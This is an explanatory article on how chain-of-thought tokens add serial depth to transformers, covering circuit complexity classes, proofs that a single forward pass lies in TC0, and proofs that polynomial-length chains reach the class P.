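# Chain of thought as a source of serial depth in transformers

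## Forward passes, reasoning tokens, work and serial depth

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes and reads back before it gives its answer. Almost all large language models are transformers, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a chain can run to many thousands of tokens. Its length is easy to count and can serve as a rough measure of how much computation went into an answer.

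People easily confuse the number of tokens a model writes before answering a question with other quantities. *Total work* is the number of elementary operations in a computation, whether a machine does them in parallel or in sequence. *Serial depth* is the length of the longest sequence of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Optimization strength, which differs from both, is how far a process pushes outcomes into a small, highly ranked part of the possibilities. Writing 10,000 tokens always takes a lot of work and allows a lot of serial depth, though the computation may not use all the depth available.

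*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces chain of thought to papers from 2021 and 2022 in which researchers prompted ordinary language models to reason out loud. From 2024, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others released reasoning models, which they train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The training is largely reinforcement learning that rewards a good final answer and does not directly supervise the chain.

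### What happens in one forward pass

A forward pass is one run through all of a transformer's layers, and it produces the next token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the steps. The input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token's identity to a vector for its position. Each later layer takes in one vector per position and outputs a new one for each.

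Each layer updates the vector at every position in two stages. The first stage, attention, is the only one that moves information between positions. For each pair of positions, the layer computes a score, which is the dot product of a "query" vector from the receiving position and a "key" vector from the sending position, divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores for each receiving position into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then uses these weights to sum "value" vectors from the sending positions and adds the result to the receiving position's vector. In the second stage, a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks the next token.

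Information moves through the layers in a fixed order, so a vector in layer 12 depends on vectors from layer 11 but never on those from layer 13. In models that generate text, a mask also limits attention to the current position and earlier ones, so position 7 in layer 12 depends on positions 1 to 7 in layer 11. If the layers are drawn as rows and the positions as columns, every step goes up a row and either stays in its column or moves right. In a model with three layers, information from the first token reaches the output after three layers of processing, whether the prompt has ten tokens or a million. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but no deeper.

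The model picks a token at its last layer and appends it to the text, and the next pass takes that token in at the first layer. Korbak and colleagues describe this as the only route by which information gets from later layers to earlier ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) say in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that writing the token "resets the 'depth'" of an intermediate result to zero, so the next pass has all its layers available for whatever comes after that result.

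A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits from the top layer back to the bottom, whereas the top layer's vector may hold thousands of numbers. Later passes can also attend to vectors computed at earlier positions, which real systems store to avoid computing them twice. But each layer reads stored vectors only from the layer below it, so storing them saves work without adding depth. Some experimental designs feed the whole top vector back in place of a token, so in those designs written text is not the only route from the top layer to the bottom.

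A transformer does roughly the same work, measured in arithmetic operations, to read a text as to write one of the same length, but writing allows much greater serial depth. A model with 60 layers processes all the positions of a 10,000-token prompt in parallel, so no path through the computation is longer than 60 layers. To write 10,000 tokens, it must run 10,000 passes one after another, since each pass needs the token from the pass before. The longest possible path is then about 600,000 layers.

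That is the longest *possible* path, however. Suppose one chain tests 1,000 candidate answers at ten tokens each, and no test uses the result of another. A second chain of the same length updates a running result 1,000 times. The two chains have the same number of tokens and take nearly the same amount of work, but the tests in the first could all have run at once, so perhaps a dozen of its steps build on each other. The *token dependency depth* measures this difference. It is the number of tokens on the longest path through a chain in which each token depends on the content of an earlier one, and it can equal the token count or fall far below it.

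### Adding eight numbers

Work and depth are older concepts than transformers, and adding eight numbers is enough to define them. One person keeping a running total does seven additions, and each has to wait for the one before. Four people can share the job and finish in three rounds. In the first round they add four pairs, in the second two of them add the four subtotals in pairs, and in the third one person adds the last two. The work, which is the total number of additions, is still 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, but the depth, which is the number of additions that have to happen one after another, falls from seven to three.

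So the total work is 7 additions either way, but the serial depth is 7 for the running total and 3 for the tree. With 1,024 numbers, both methods need 1,023 additions, but the running total takes 1,023 rounds and the tree takes 10.

The example also shows that a procedure can be deeper than its problem requires. A model that writes a running total, one token per step, follows a procedure of depth 7 for a problem that needs only depth 3. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore defines the depth of a function as the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes it. This equals, up to a constant factor, the shortest time in which a machine with one processor for every operation could compute the function. Without the size limit, every problem would be shallow, because a circuit could be a giant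 table with the answer to every possible input.

We usually can't find a task's minimum serial depth, because we would have to rule out every way of rearranging the computation into fewer sequential steps. For some tasks, nobody has found such a rearrangement. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after division by a large modulus, and repeating this 10,000 times. The standard conjecture in cryptography is that parallel hardware can't substantially shorten this computation as long as the modulus's prime factors are secret. Li and colleagues test small transformers on a version of this task, called iterated squaring, though they acknowledge that their version doesn't fully meet the conjecture's conditions.

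### Circuits and the classes they define

Proofs about depth require a precise model of computation, and researchers on transformers mostly use the Boolean circuit, a network of gates without loops. Each gate takes in bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, a NOT gate if its single input is 0, and a majority gate if more than half of its inputs are 1. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, which represents total work. Its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which represents serial depth.

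How much a circuit can compute per unit of depth depends on how many inputs each gate can take. With two-input gates, an output needs at least three levels to depend on eight bits. A majority gate with unlimited inputs can determine in one step whether a million bits contain more ones than zeros. An attention layer resembles this kind of gate because it sums over all positions at once, and theorists who describe a transformer as having constant depth are using gates with unlimited inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count two-input operations, so the attention sum takes a tree whose depth is the base-2 logarithm of the number of positions.

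A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a general method for a problem corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each input length *n*. Theorists study how the circuits' size and depth grow with *n*. They usually add a uniformity condition, which requires that a simple program can output the circuit for any *n*. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) points out that without this condition, a family can "solve" problems that no algorithm solves, because its designer can build the answers into the circuits.

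Five classes of problems recur in the literature on chains of thought. In the table, "polynomial size" means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with wide AND and OR gates and NOT gates | Adding two *n*-bit numbers |
| TC0 | The same circuits with majority gates as well | Parity: whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones |
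| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size with gates of at most two inputs, and depth proportional to log *n* | Finding the value of a true/false formula |
| L | An ordinary program whose working memory is proportional to log *n*, enough for a few pointers into the input | Whether a path connects two points in an undirected network |
| P | An ordinary sequential program whose number of steps is polynomial in *n* | Whether a list of facts and if-then rules is free of contradiction (Horn satisfiability) |

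Each class contains the ones above it. TC0 contains AC0 because it only adds majority gates, and NC1 contains TC0 because a small tree of two-input gates of logarithmic depth can replace any majority gate. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, as of August 2026 only the step from AC0 to TC0 has been proved strict, by a theorem from the 1980s showing that no AC0 circuit family computes majority, and it remains open whether TC0 equals all of P.

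Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) note in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that nobody has proved that even one polynomial-time problem lies outside TC0. Most theorists believe that many do, and they usually state this belief as the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Any claim that a familiar task is too serial for TC0 depends on this conjecture or a similar one. Claims about AC0 can be proved without such a conjecture, as has been done for the claim that parity lies outside AC0.

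Theorists use *complete* problems to get from a conjecture about classes to a claim about a particular task. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it with very little computation. If a TC0 circuit family solved one NC1-complete problem, every problem in NC1 would be in TC0. Formula evaluation is complete for NC1, the network problem for L and Horn satisfiability for P.

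In this literature, "serial" is used for very different amounts of depth. Li and colleagues apply "inherently serial" to NC1-complete problems, where depth grows only as the logarithm of the input size, so doubling the input adds one level or a few. At *n* = 1,000, the base-2 logarithm is about 10. P-complete problems are generally believed to need more depth than any fixed power of log *n*.

### How many bits per number

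Circuits work on bits and transformers work on numbers, so every comparison between them must assume a precision, which is the number of bits the transformer uses to store each value. This assumption determines whether a single forward pass falls in AC0, in TC0 or in neither.

Early theoretical papers allowed unlimited precision, so one number could hold an entire text in its digits. The resulting transformers can imitate any computer program, which no real model with real arithmetic does. Li and colleagues instead use a fixed number of bits, regardless of input length, and round after every operation. This is closer to actual hardware, but it limits attention over long inputs. To average over *n* positions, attention must give each a weight of 1/*n*, which rounds to zero when *n* is large enough. Such a transformer cannot count over long inputs, so it has no equivalent of a majority gate.

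Most theorems therefore use a compromise, logarithmic precision, where the number of bits grows in proportion to log *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal argue for it because it provides enough bits to number the positions and point from one to any other, but too few to pack the whole input into a single value. Numbering the 2,048 tokens in GPT-3's window takes 11 bits, and numbering the 256,000 in the windows Kolaitis and Sengupta mention takes 18. Real models commonly use 16 or 32 bits per number, which is at least comparable.

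When a machine rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A proof that relies on rearranging a long sum into a tree therefore does not directly apply. Li and colleagues redo the analysis for step-by-step rounding, but leave some combinations of precision and rounding open.

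Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that no physical machine has precision that grows with its input. Their results, like nearly all results of this kind, describe what happens once *n* is large enough, so they do not rule out a real model solving hard problems in a single pass when the input is short.

### Word problems

Experiments on serial depth need a task that is simple to state, easy to generate at any length, and whose place in the classes above is well understood. The usual choice is the *word problem* of a group. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube or the rearrangements of a row of objects. The "word" is a list of these operations, and the task is to find the single operation that has the same effect as applying them all in order.

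Suppose three balls are in a row, A B C. Swapping the balls in places 1 and 2 gives B A C, and then swapping those in places 2 and 3 gives B C A. The product of the two swaps is the rearrangement from A B C to B C A. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives A C B and then C A B, so the order matters. A solver who reads a list of swaps from left to right only has to remember the current arrangement, which is why *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) treats each permutation as an action and the running product as a state.

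Some word problems need no such tracking. The two operations on a light switch, flip and leave alone, form a group whose word problem is parity, or whether the number of flips is odd. When order doesn't matter, counting is enough, and majority gates can count. TC0 circuits can also solve the word problem of every finite *solvable* group, including some in which order matters, such as the groups of rearrangements of three or four objects. Roughly, a group is solvable if it can be broken down into layers within which order doesn't matter.

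This fails with five objects. The group of all rearrangements of five objects, S5, has 120 elements. The 60 that can be produced by an even number of swaps form A5, the smallest non-solvable group. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is NC1-complete. So unless TC0 equals NC1, no TC0 circuit family can track five objects through arbitrarily many rearrangements.

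Multiplying a list of permutations still doesn't require much serial depth. Group multiplication is associative, so a tree works here as it did for addition, and 1,024 permutations take ten rounds of pairwise multiplication. A chain that writes down the running product takes 1,023 steps over the same list. S5 and A5 serve as test cases because multiplying their elements is believed to be just beyond what constant depth can do.

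The word problem of S5 also appears in less artificial tasks. Merrill and colleagues show that it can be encoded as tracking a chess position when the notation gives only the start and end square of each move. They point to evaluating short programs and following stories in which characters trade possessions as other examples. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that tracking five or more identical objects in video as they change places is at least as hard as the word problem of S5.

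The problem varies between papers. Li and colleagues state their theorem for a yes-or-no version, in which the task is to decide whether the product leaves everything where it started. He and colleagues ask for the product itself, which a blind guess on A5 gets right one time in 60. If the question is where one particular ball ends up, a blind guess is right one time in five.

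## Proofs about what one forward pass cannot compute

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it should fail on problems that need more consecutive steps as they get longer. This is harder to prove than it sounds, because a single layer can do a lot of computation in parallel. The standard proof shows that a constant-depth threshold circuit can simulate the whole forward pass, which places it in TC0.

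### Rebuilding a transformer from threshold gates

Merrill and Sabharwal consider a transformer whose number of layers stays fixed while the input length *n* grows. The vector at each position takes up *c* · log *n* bits, for some constant *c*. They build a circuit for each operation in a layer.

At position *i*, an attention head computes

a_i = Σ_j ( s(h_i, h_j) / Z_i ) · h_j,  where Z_i = Σ_j s(h_i, h_j).

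Here h_j is the vector at position j from the layer below, s is the score for a pair of positions, and Z_i is the sum of the scores. The proof holds for any score function that works within the precision limit, including softmax and its variants.

Every part of this formula except the two sums depends on only a few bits. A score depends on two vectors with 2*c* · log *n* bits in total, so they can take only *n* to the power 2*c* different values. A circuit can store the answer for each value in a table. For each possible input, the circuit has an AND gate that outputs 1 only for that input. For each output bit, it has an OR gate that takes the OR of the AND gates for the inputs where that bit should be 1. With a layer of NOT gates in front, the circuit has depth 3 for any function. At *n* = 1,000, a table for ten bits has about *n* rows, and a table for twenty bits has about *n*².

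The circuit needs threshold gates, which test whether at least *k* of their inputs are 1, to compute the sums. Each sum adds *n* numbers, which together have too many bits for a lookup table. The circuit shifts each number's binary point to make it a whole number, adds the whole numbers exactly, and then cuts the total back to the permitted precision.

To see how addition can take constant depth, suppose 1,000 whole numbers are written in binary, one under another. For every column, threshold gates test in parallel whether it contains at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to 1,000. Their outputs give the column's count, which fits in ten bits. Lining up these counts by place value produces ten new numbers with the same total as the original 1,000. Known constant-depth circuits can add that few numbers.

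If the addition circuit has depth *D*, one layer needs depth 3 for the scores, *D* for Z_i, 3 for the weighted vectors, *D* for their sum and 3 for the feed-forward network, or 9 + 2*D*. The circuits for different positions and heads run in parallel, so they add gates but not depth. The input layer adds another 3, so a transformer of *L* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + *L*(9 + 2*D*), which is 543 + 120*D* for 60 layers. This depth is the same for every input length *n*, because neither *L* nor *D* depends on *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a program with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for any *n*, so the circuits meet the uniformity condition.

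These tables would be too large to build. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, so its table would have 2^65,536 rows. At *n* = 1,000,000 this is roughly *n* to the power 3,300, but it still counts as polynomial in the theorem because the exponent doesn't grow with *n*.

The bound implies that, unless TC0 equals P, no such transformer can exactly solve systems of linear equations, solve Horn satisfiability, or decide whether a given grammar generates a given string, at every input length. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that there is a general "parallelism tradeoff", in which any architecture parallel enough to train at massive scale would have similar limits.

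TC0 is also close to the best possible bound. Li and colleagues prove that log-precision transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with 2*d* layers can run any threshold circuit of depth *d* described in its prompt. A single pass can therefore do substantial parallel computation. Their TC0 bound stops applying once the model reads its own earlier output, which their formal setup excludes.

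### Coarser and finer arithmetic

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that transformers remain in TC0 even when the precision is raised from log *n* bits to any polynomial in *n*, so the limit does not come from the restriction to log *n* bits. At *n* = 1,000, for example, each number could have a million bits instead of about ten. The result holds because constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply, divide and approximate exponentials even for numbers of that length.

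Both proofs assume that the transformer adds all the numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Li and colleagues prove that the TC0 bound still holds at logarithmic precision when rounding happens at each step, as on real hardware, if the numbers are fixed-point, meaning that the binary point stays in one place. They leave the question open for floating-point numbers, which language models use. Chiang limits the error of the final output instead of choosing a rounding rule, and also obtains the TC0 bound.

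When the number of bits is fixed, Li and colleagues get a tighter bound, AC0, even with rounding at every step. Their proof treats the running sum as the state of a machine that reads one number at a time and has a fixed number of states. Rounded addition preserves order: if one running sum is at least as large as another, it still is after the same number is added to both. So if some list of numbers takes the sum from 3 up to 5, the same list starting from 5 must end at 5 or higher, and repeating it can never bring the sum back to 3. A machine that cannot cycle between different states when the same list repeats cannot alternate between "odd so far" and "even so far". By a classical theorem, machines without such cycles have AC0 circuits.

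Since parity lies outside AC0, no constant-precision transformer can compute it in one pass at every length. This result does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Such a transformer also cannot solve the word problem of S5 in one pass at every length, because parity reduces to it. If each 1 becomes a swap of the first two of the five objects and each 0 leaves them all in place, the objects end in their original order exactly when the number of 1s is even.

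With logarithmic precision, a transformer can count, so it can solve parity in one pass. It still cannot solve the S5 word problem in one pass if TC0 differs from NC1, because that problem is NC1-complete. If the two classes were equal, the S5 result would no longer follow, but the parity result would still hold.

| Bits per number | One pass lies in | Parity | Word problem of S5 |
|---|---|---|---|
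| Fixed | AC0 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Proportional to log *n* | TC0 | Possible | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Polynomial in *n* | TC0 | Possible | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

"Impossible" here means no setting of the weights gives the right answer on every input of every length. The results in the two lower rows assume that the transformer computes sums exactly and rounds only once, at the end.

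S5 belongs to a family of tasks called *regular languages*, which a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one left-to-right reading. Chiang points to a theorem that every regular language either is NC1-complete or lies in ACC0, a class that adds gates for counting modulo a fixed number to AC0. In a simplified model of attention, where each position averages over its highest-scoring positions, a transformer with suitable position vectors can recognize every regular language in ACC0. It cannot recognize any of the NC1-complete ones unless TC0 equals NC1.

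Details of the architecture can shrink the class of solvable problems much further. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) reports a result by Li and Cotterell that text-generating transformers with fixed-precision floating-point numbers and no position vectors can solve exactly the problems solvable by a machine that never returns to a state it has left. The paper itself studies the older design, in which a separate part of the network reads the input, also without position vectors. Such a model can recognize that a text has exactly five *a*'s but not that it has more *a*'s than *b*'s. Most language models encode position, so neither result describes them directly.

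### A lower bound without a conjecture

Proving the S5 result unconditionally would require a lower bound on threshold circuits that nobody knows how to prove. The best known bounds for circuits of a given depth show only that certain problems need slightly more than *n* wires. Simulating one attention layer already takes about *n*² wires, so bounds of that strength are too weak to show that a transformer cannot solve a problem.

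Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, get around this by using the mask that stops each position from attending to later ones. Their task is a series of table lookups. With three tables, the model looks up a starting value in table 1, uses the result and the first number of a query to look up a value in table 2, and uses that value and the query's second number to look up the answer in table 3. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order, followed by the starting value and the query. Because table 3 comes first, the layers cannot use the later parts of the prompt, which determine the row needed, when they process that table.

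The proof treats the transformer as a game between players who each hold one part of the prompt. Each layer is one round, in which every player receives a message from each player whose part comes earlier in the prompt. No messages go the other way, because the causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. The messages are short because attention passes on only weighted sums. Each message has at most 2*Hdp* bits for each token the receiving player holds, where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* the number of values per head and *p* the number of bits per value.

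Chen and colleagues then go through the rounds in order and construct, for each, a large set of table contents that all produce the same messages. After the last round, the set still contains two versions of the final table with different correct answers. The player at the end of the prompt has received the same messages in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in at least one.

The theorem says that a transformer with *L* layers cannot solve the task with *L* tables whenever

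*H* · *d* · *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)).

Chen and colleagues prove that for every fixed number of layers *L*, there is a task that a transformer with *L* layers can do only if its width grows as a power of *n*. A transformer with *L* + 1 layers can solve the same task with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log *n*, so the task is well inside TC0. The result depends on the one-way flow of information in text-generating models, because without the causal mask, a number of layers proportional to log *L* is enough.

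*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves an earlier unconditional limit, but it applies only to a single layer composing two functions, and only when the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the communication game of Chen and colleagues to derive width bounds for a related lookup task.

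### From growing inputs to one finite model

For two layers, the exponent in Chen and colleagues' condition is 2^(−8), or 1/256. With a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is 1,000,000^(1/256), or about 1.06. The left-hand side is a product of three whole numbers, and it is at least 20 because the paper assumes at least log *n* bits of precision. The condition therefore fails for every two-layer transformer that reads a million tokens, however small, so the theorem does not apply to any of them. With the paper's parameters, the hard prompt for two layers has at least 2^448 tokens, or about 10^135, compared with around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

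Deeper models are even further from the range where the theorem applies. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers and an *Hdp* of 57,344. Kurtulush (2026) calculates in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that its prompt would need at least about 10^(10^34.4) tokens for the condition to hold.

The TC0 and AC0 bounds have a related weakness in that they apply to inputs that can grow without limit, while a trained model has a limited context. A model that reads at most a million tokens has a finite number of possible inputs, and a large enough lookup table, written as a circuit of depth 3, gives the right answer to all of them. A polynomial limit on the number of gates is meaningful only when the input length can grow. The theorems also don't give the input length at which failure begins.

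The S5 word problem shows that a model with a fixed number of layers could still handle very long inputs. Multiplying a million permutations pairwise, in a tree, takes 20 rounds. In each round, a position fetches one other product and combines it with its own, which is a lookup among 120 × 120 = 14,400 cases. If a model spends three layers on each round, 60 layers are enough. No fixed number of layers can carry out this method at every length, but a real model only has to handle inputs that fit in its context. The limit is much tighter for problems believed to need depth proportional to their number of steps, such as iterated squaring, where 60 layers would be enough for only a modest number of squarings.

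Limited precision could restrict transformers at ordinary input lengths. The common 16-bit "half precision" floating-point format has 11 significant bits, so a running count gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 has no exact representation and rounds back down. Hardware usually accumulates sums in 32 bits, where a count gets stuck at about 16.8 million.

For a single trained model, a bound of this kind mainly matters as problems get longer. The proofs cover every setting of the weights, so more training can't make the same network solve a problem outside the class exactly at every length. To do that, the width, the number of layers (some theorists study models whose depth increases with the input) or the number of tokens the model writes has to grow with the problem. The bounds concern exact solutions. Merrill and Sabharwal note that they often extend to approximate ones, but only where complexity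 theorists have proved that approximation is hard too.

Defenders of the theorems reply that experimenters can test the trend the theorems predict, even at lengths where the formulas rule nothing out. If serial depth is the limit, accuracy without a chain of thought should fall as a problem needs more dependent steps, and adding layers should delay the fall. Accuracy should fall less on a parallelizable problem of the same length, and writing down the intermediate results should remove most of the difference. The parallelizable problem serves as a control, because longer problems offer more chances for error of any kind. Merrill and Sabharwal also propose using such a test to learn about the problem itself. If a transformer trained on a problem believed to be outside TC0 generalized perfectly to harder cases than it had seen, that would be a hint that the problem is in TC0 after all.

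Kurtulush accepts that the formal bound never applies to real models, and instead tests the direction of the effect it predicts on three of them, with and without a chain of thought. Accuracy fell as the questions needed more dependent steps when the models answered without a chain, but stayed roughly level when they used one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the chain raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 23% to 91%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test mostly of knowledge, it raised the same model's accuracy from 74% to only 79%.

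These results fit the prediction but are only loosely connected to the theorems. Kurtulush labels GSM8K "P-complete", a term that applies to problems of unlimited length, but GSM8K questions take two to eight steps and even the smallest model has 28 layers. His sorting of the tests into types of computation is also questionable. When a separate language model classified the questions, its agreement with his labels was 0.29, where 1 is perfect and the target set in advance was 0.7. Nor does the number of layers predict the scores without a chain of thought. Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, got 14% on GSM8K, while Qwen-2.5-7B, with 28, got 23%. The scores evidently depend on what a model has learned to do in one pass as well as on its number of layers, and the theorems can't be used to separate the two effects on problems this short.

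## Proofs that reasoning tokens extend transformers up to polynomial time

A transformer that reads back its own output can run any computer program if it has exact arithmetic and no limit on the number of passes. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved this in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* by showing how a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

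A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table of rules, which gives a symbol to write in the cell, a new state, and a direction to move the head by one cell. Any program for an ordinary computer can run on a Turing machine with at most a polynomial slowdown.

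The proof makes generous assumptions. The transformer calculates with fractions of unlimited precision and receives the position of each token as part of its input. It replaces softmax with *hard attention*, which averages over only the highest-scoring positions. Each pass also takes in the whole output vector of the previous pass, so the chain consists of vectors rather than text.

Without these assumptions, writing tokens may add nothing. Ahvonen and colleagues show this for the same design with fixed precision, softmax and no position vectors. Its output either ends or enters a loop in which no token occurs twice, and a logical formula can specify the whole output without taking any of it as input. However many tokens such a model writes, it can only count tokens in the prompt up to some maximum.

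Pérez and colleagues also set no limit on the number of passes, so their theorem doesn't show what a chain of 1,000 tokens adds, or whether 10,000 tokens would add more.

### Chain length and computing power

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, count the tokens. They write CoT(*t*(*n*)) for the problems that some transformer can solve with a chain of about *t*(*n*) tokens on inputs of length *n*. TIME(*t*(*n*)) stands for the problems that some Turing machine, possibly with several tapes, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps. "About" allows for any constant factor. Their main theorem is

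TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ TIME(*t*(*n*)² + *n*²),

where ⊆ means that every problem in the class on the left is also in the class on the right. The right-hand side leaves out logarithmic factors. So *t* tokens can do at least as much as *t* steps of a Turing machine, and at most as much as roughly *t*² + *n*² steps. A second upper bound limits memory: a Turing machine that uses about *t*(*n*) + log *n* cells of tape can solve every problem in CoT(*t*(*n*)).

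The theorem covers the design of current language models, with logarithmic precision and one set of weights for all input lengths. The upper bounds hold for standard transformers. The lower bound, that *t* tokens can replace *t* steps, needs hard attention. It also needs two smaller changes, so that each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself, and each layer can normalize a chosen part of a vector separately.

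A chain whose length grows only as log *n* adds little. The memory bound places the problems it can solve in L, and Li and colleagues lower this to TC0, the same class as for a single pass. A circuit can check every possible chain in parallel and keep the one in which each token is what the transformer would have written. At *n* = 1,000, a chain of ten tokens with two possible values each can take only 1,024 forms. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible chains of length log *n* is about *n* to the power 17, which is still polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal say they know of no reasoning problem for which a logarithmic chain helps.

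A transformer can recognize any regular language with a chain of thought proportional to the input length *n*. A finite automaton recognizes such a language in *n* steps, and the transformer needs *n* + 1 tokens to simulate it. This includes the word problem of S5, which transformers are believed to be unable to solve in a single pass.

Any problem that a transformer can solve with a linear chain can be solved in at most about *n*² steps and with memory proportional to *n*. The memory bound means that all of these problems are context-sensitive languages, the second-broadest class in Noam Chomsky's classification of formal grammars, where regular languages are the narrowest. The time bound makes it unlikely that a linear chain can handle every context-free language, the class that describes nested structures such as matching brackets, because that would imply a way to parse them in about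 *n*² steps, and the fastest known method takes about *n*^2.37.

If the chain's length can be any polynomial in *n*, the transformer solves exactly the problems in P. If a Turing machine can solve a problem in *n*^*c* steps, the transformer can solve it with *n*^*c* tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce a chain of *n*^*c* tokens in about *n*^(2*c*) steps, which is still polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They add that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

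| Length of the chain | Enough for | Nothing beyond |
|---|---|---|
| None | Parity | TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | No known problem that needs it | TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Every regular language, including the word problem of S5 | Time *n*² and memory *n* |
| Proportional to *n*² | Finding a path in a network of one-way links | Time *n*⁴ and memory *n*² |
| Any polynomial in *n* | All of P, including Horn satisfiability | P |
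| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute | The same |

All rows except the last assume logarithmic precision, and the times leave out logarithmic factors.

### A Turing machine in four tokens

The proof of the lower bound uses a transformer that simulates a Turing machine by writing one token for each step. The tape can grow without limit, so no vector of fixed size can hold it. Each token therefore records only what changed in that step, namely the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. The transformer reconstructs the rest from the history of tokens.

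A Turing machine can negate a binary number the way computers do, by flipping every digit and then adding one. It starts at the leftmost digit in a state called Flip, in which it moves right, changing each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0. When it reaches a blank cell, it turns back and enters a state called Add. In Add, it moves left, changing each 1 to 0, until it finds a 0, which it changes to 1 before halting. It also halts if it runs off the left end of the number.

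There are three states, three symbols (0, 1 and blank) and two directions, so 18 different tokens can describe every possible step. On the input 01, the chain has four tokens.

| Token | Head over | Symbol there, and its source | The token records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0, from the prompt | Flip, wrote 1, moved right |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 1, from the prompt | Flip, wrote 0, moved right |
| 3 | Cell 3 | Blank, past the end of the prompt | Add, wrote blank, moved left |
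| 4 | Cell 2 | 0, from token 2 | Halt, wrote 1, moved left |

To write token 4, the transformer first has to find where the machine's head is. One attention head averages the moves in the tokens so far, counting right as +1 and left as −1. The average over the three tokens is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, so the machine's head is one cell to the right of where it started, over cell 2.

The transformer then needs the current contents of cell 2. The prompt has a 1 there, but the machine has since overwritten it. A second attention head finds the most recent token that the transformer wrote while the machine's head was over cell 2. That is token 2, which records that the machine wrote a 0.

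The last token gives the current state, Add. The feed-forward network looks up the rule for the state Add and the symbol 0, which is to write 1, move left and halt. The table of rules never grows, so a network of fixed size can store it.

After the machine halts, the transformer fetches the latest symbol written in each cell and prints the answer. Cell 1 has a 1 from token 1 and cell 2 has a 1 from token 4, so it prints 11, the two-digit code for minus one. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the machine has a separate read-only input tape and can have several work tapes, so each token lists more symbols and moves. The finding and lookup steps work the same way.

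### Comparing positions with limited precision

Finding earlier visits to a cell is the hardest part of the construction. Averaging gives the head's position divided by the number of tokens so far, and the divisor changes at every token. A position of 3 becomes 0.3 after ten tokens and 0.15 after twenty, so two visits to the same cell produce different values.

Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalization, an operation in most transformers that shifts a vector to have mean zero and rescales it to a fixed length. The transformer also computes 1 divided by the number of tokens, again by averaging. After ten tokens it has the pair (0.3, 0.1), and after twenty it has (0.15, 0.05). It extends each pair (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y*, −*x*, −*y*) and normalizes. Both pairs become (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22), because rescaling removes the effect of the number of tokens. The dot product of two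 such vectors is 1 if the positions are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so hard attention can pick out the matches. A small penalty that shrinks over time makes the latest match score highest.

A dot product below 1 can still be very close to 1, however. For positions 2 and 3, it is 0.99. For positions 1,000 and 1,001, it falls short of 1 by about 5 parts in 10 trillion. From about position 64 onwards, the scores of the correct cell and a neighboring cell are equal when rounded to an ordinary 32-bit number.

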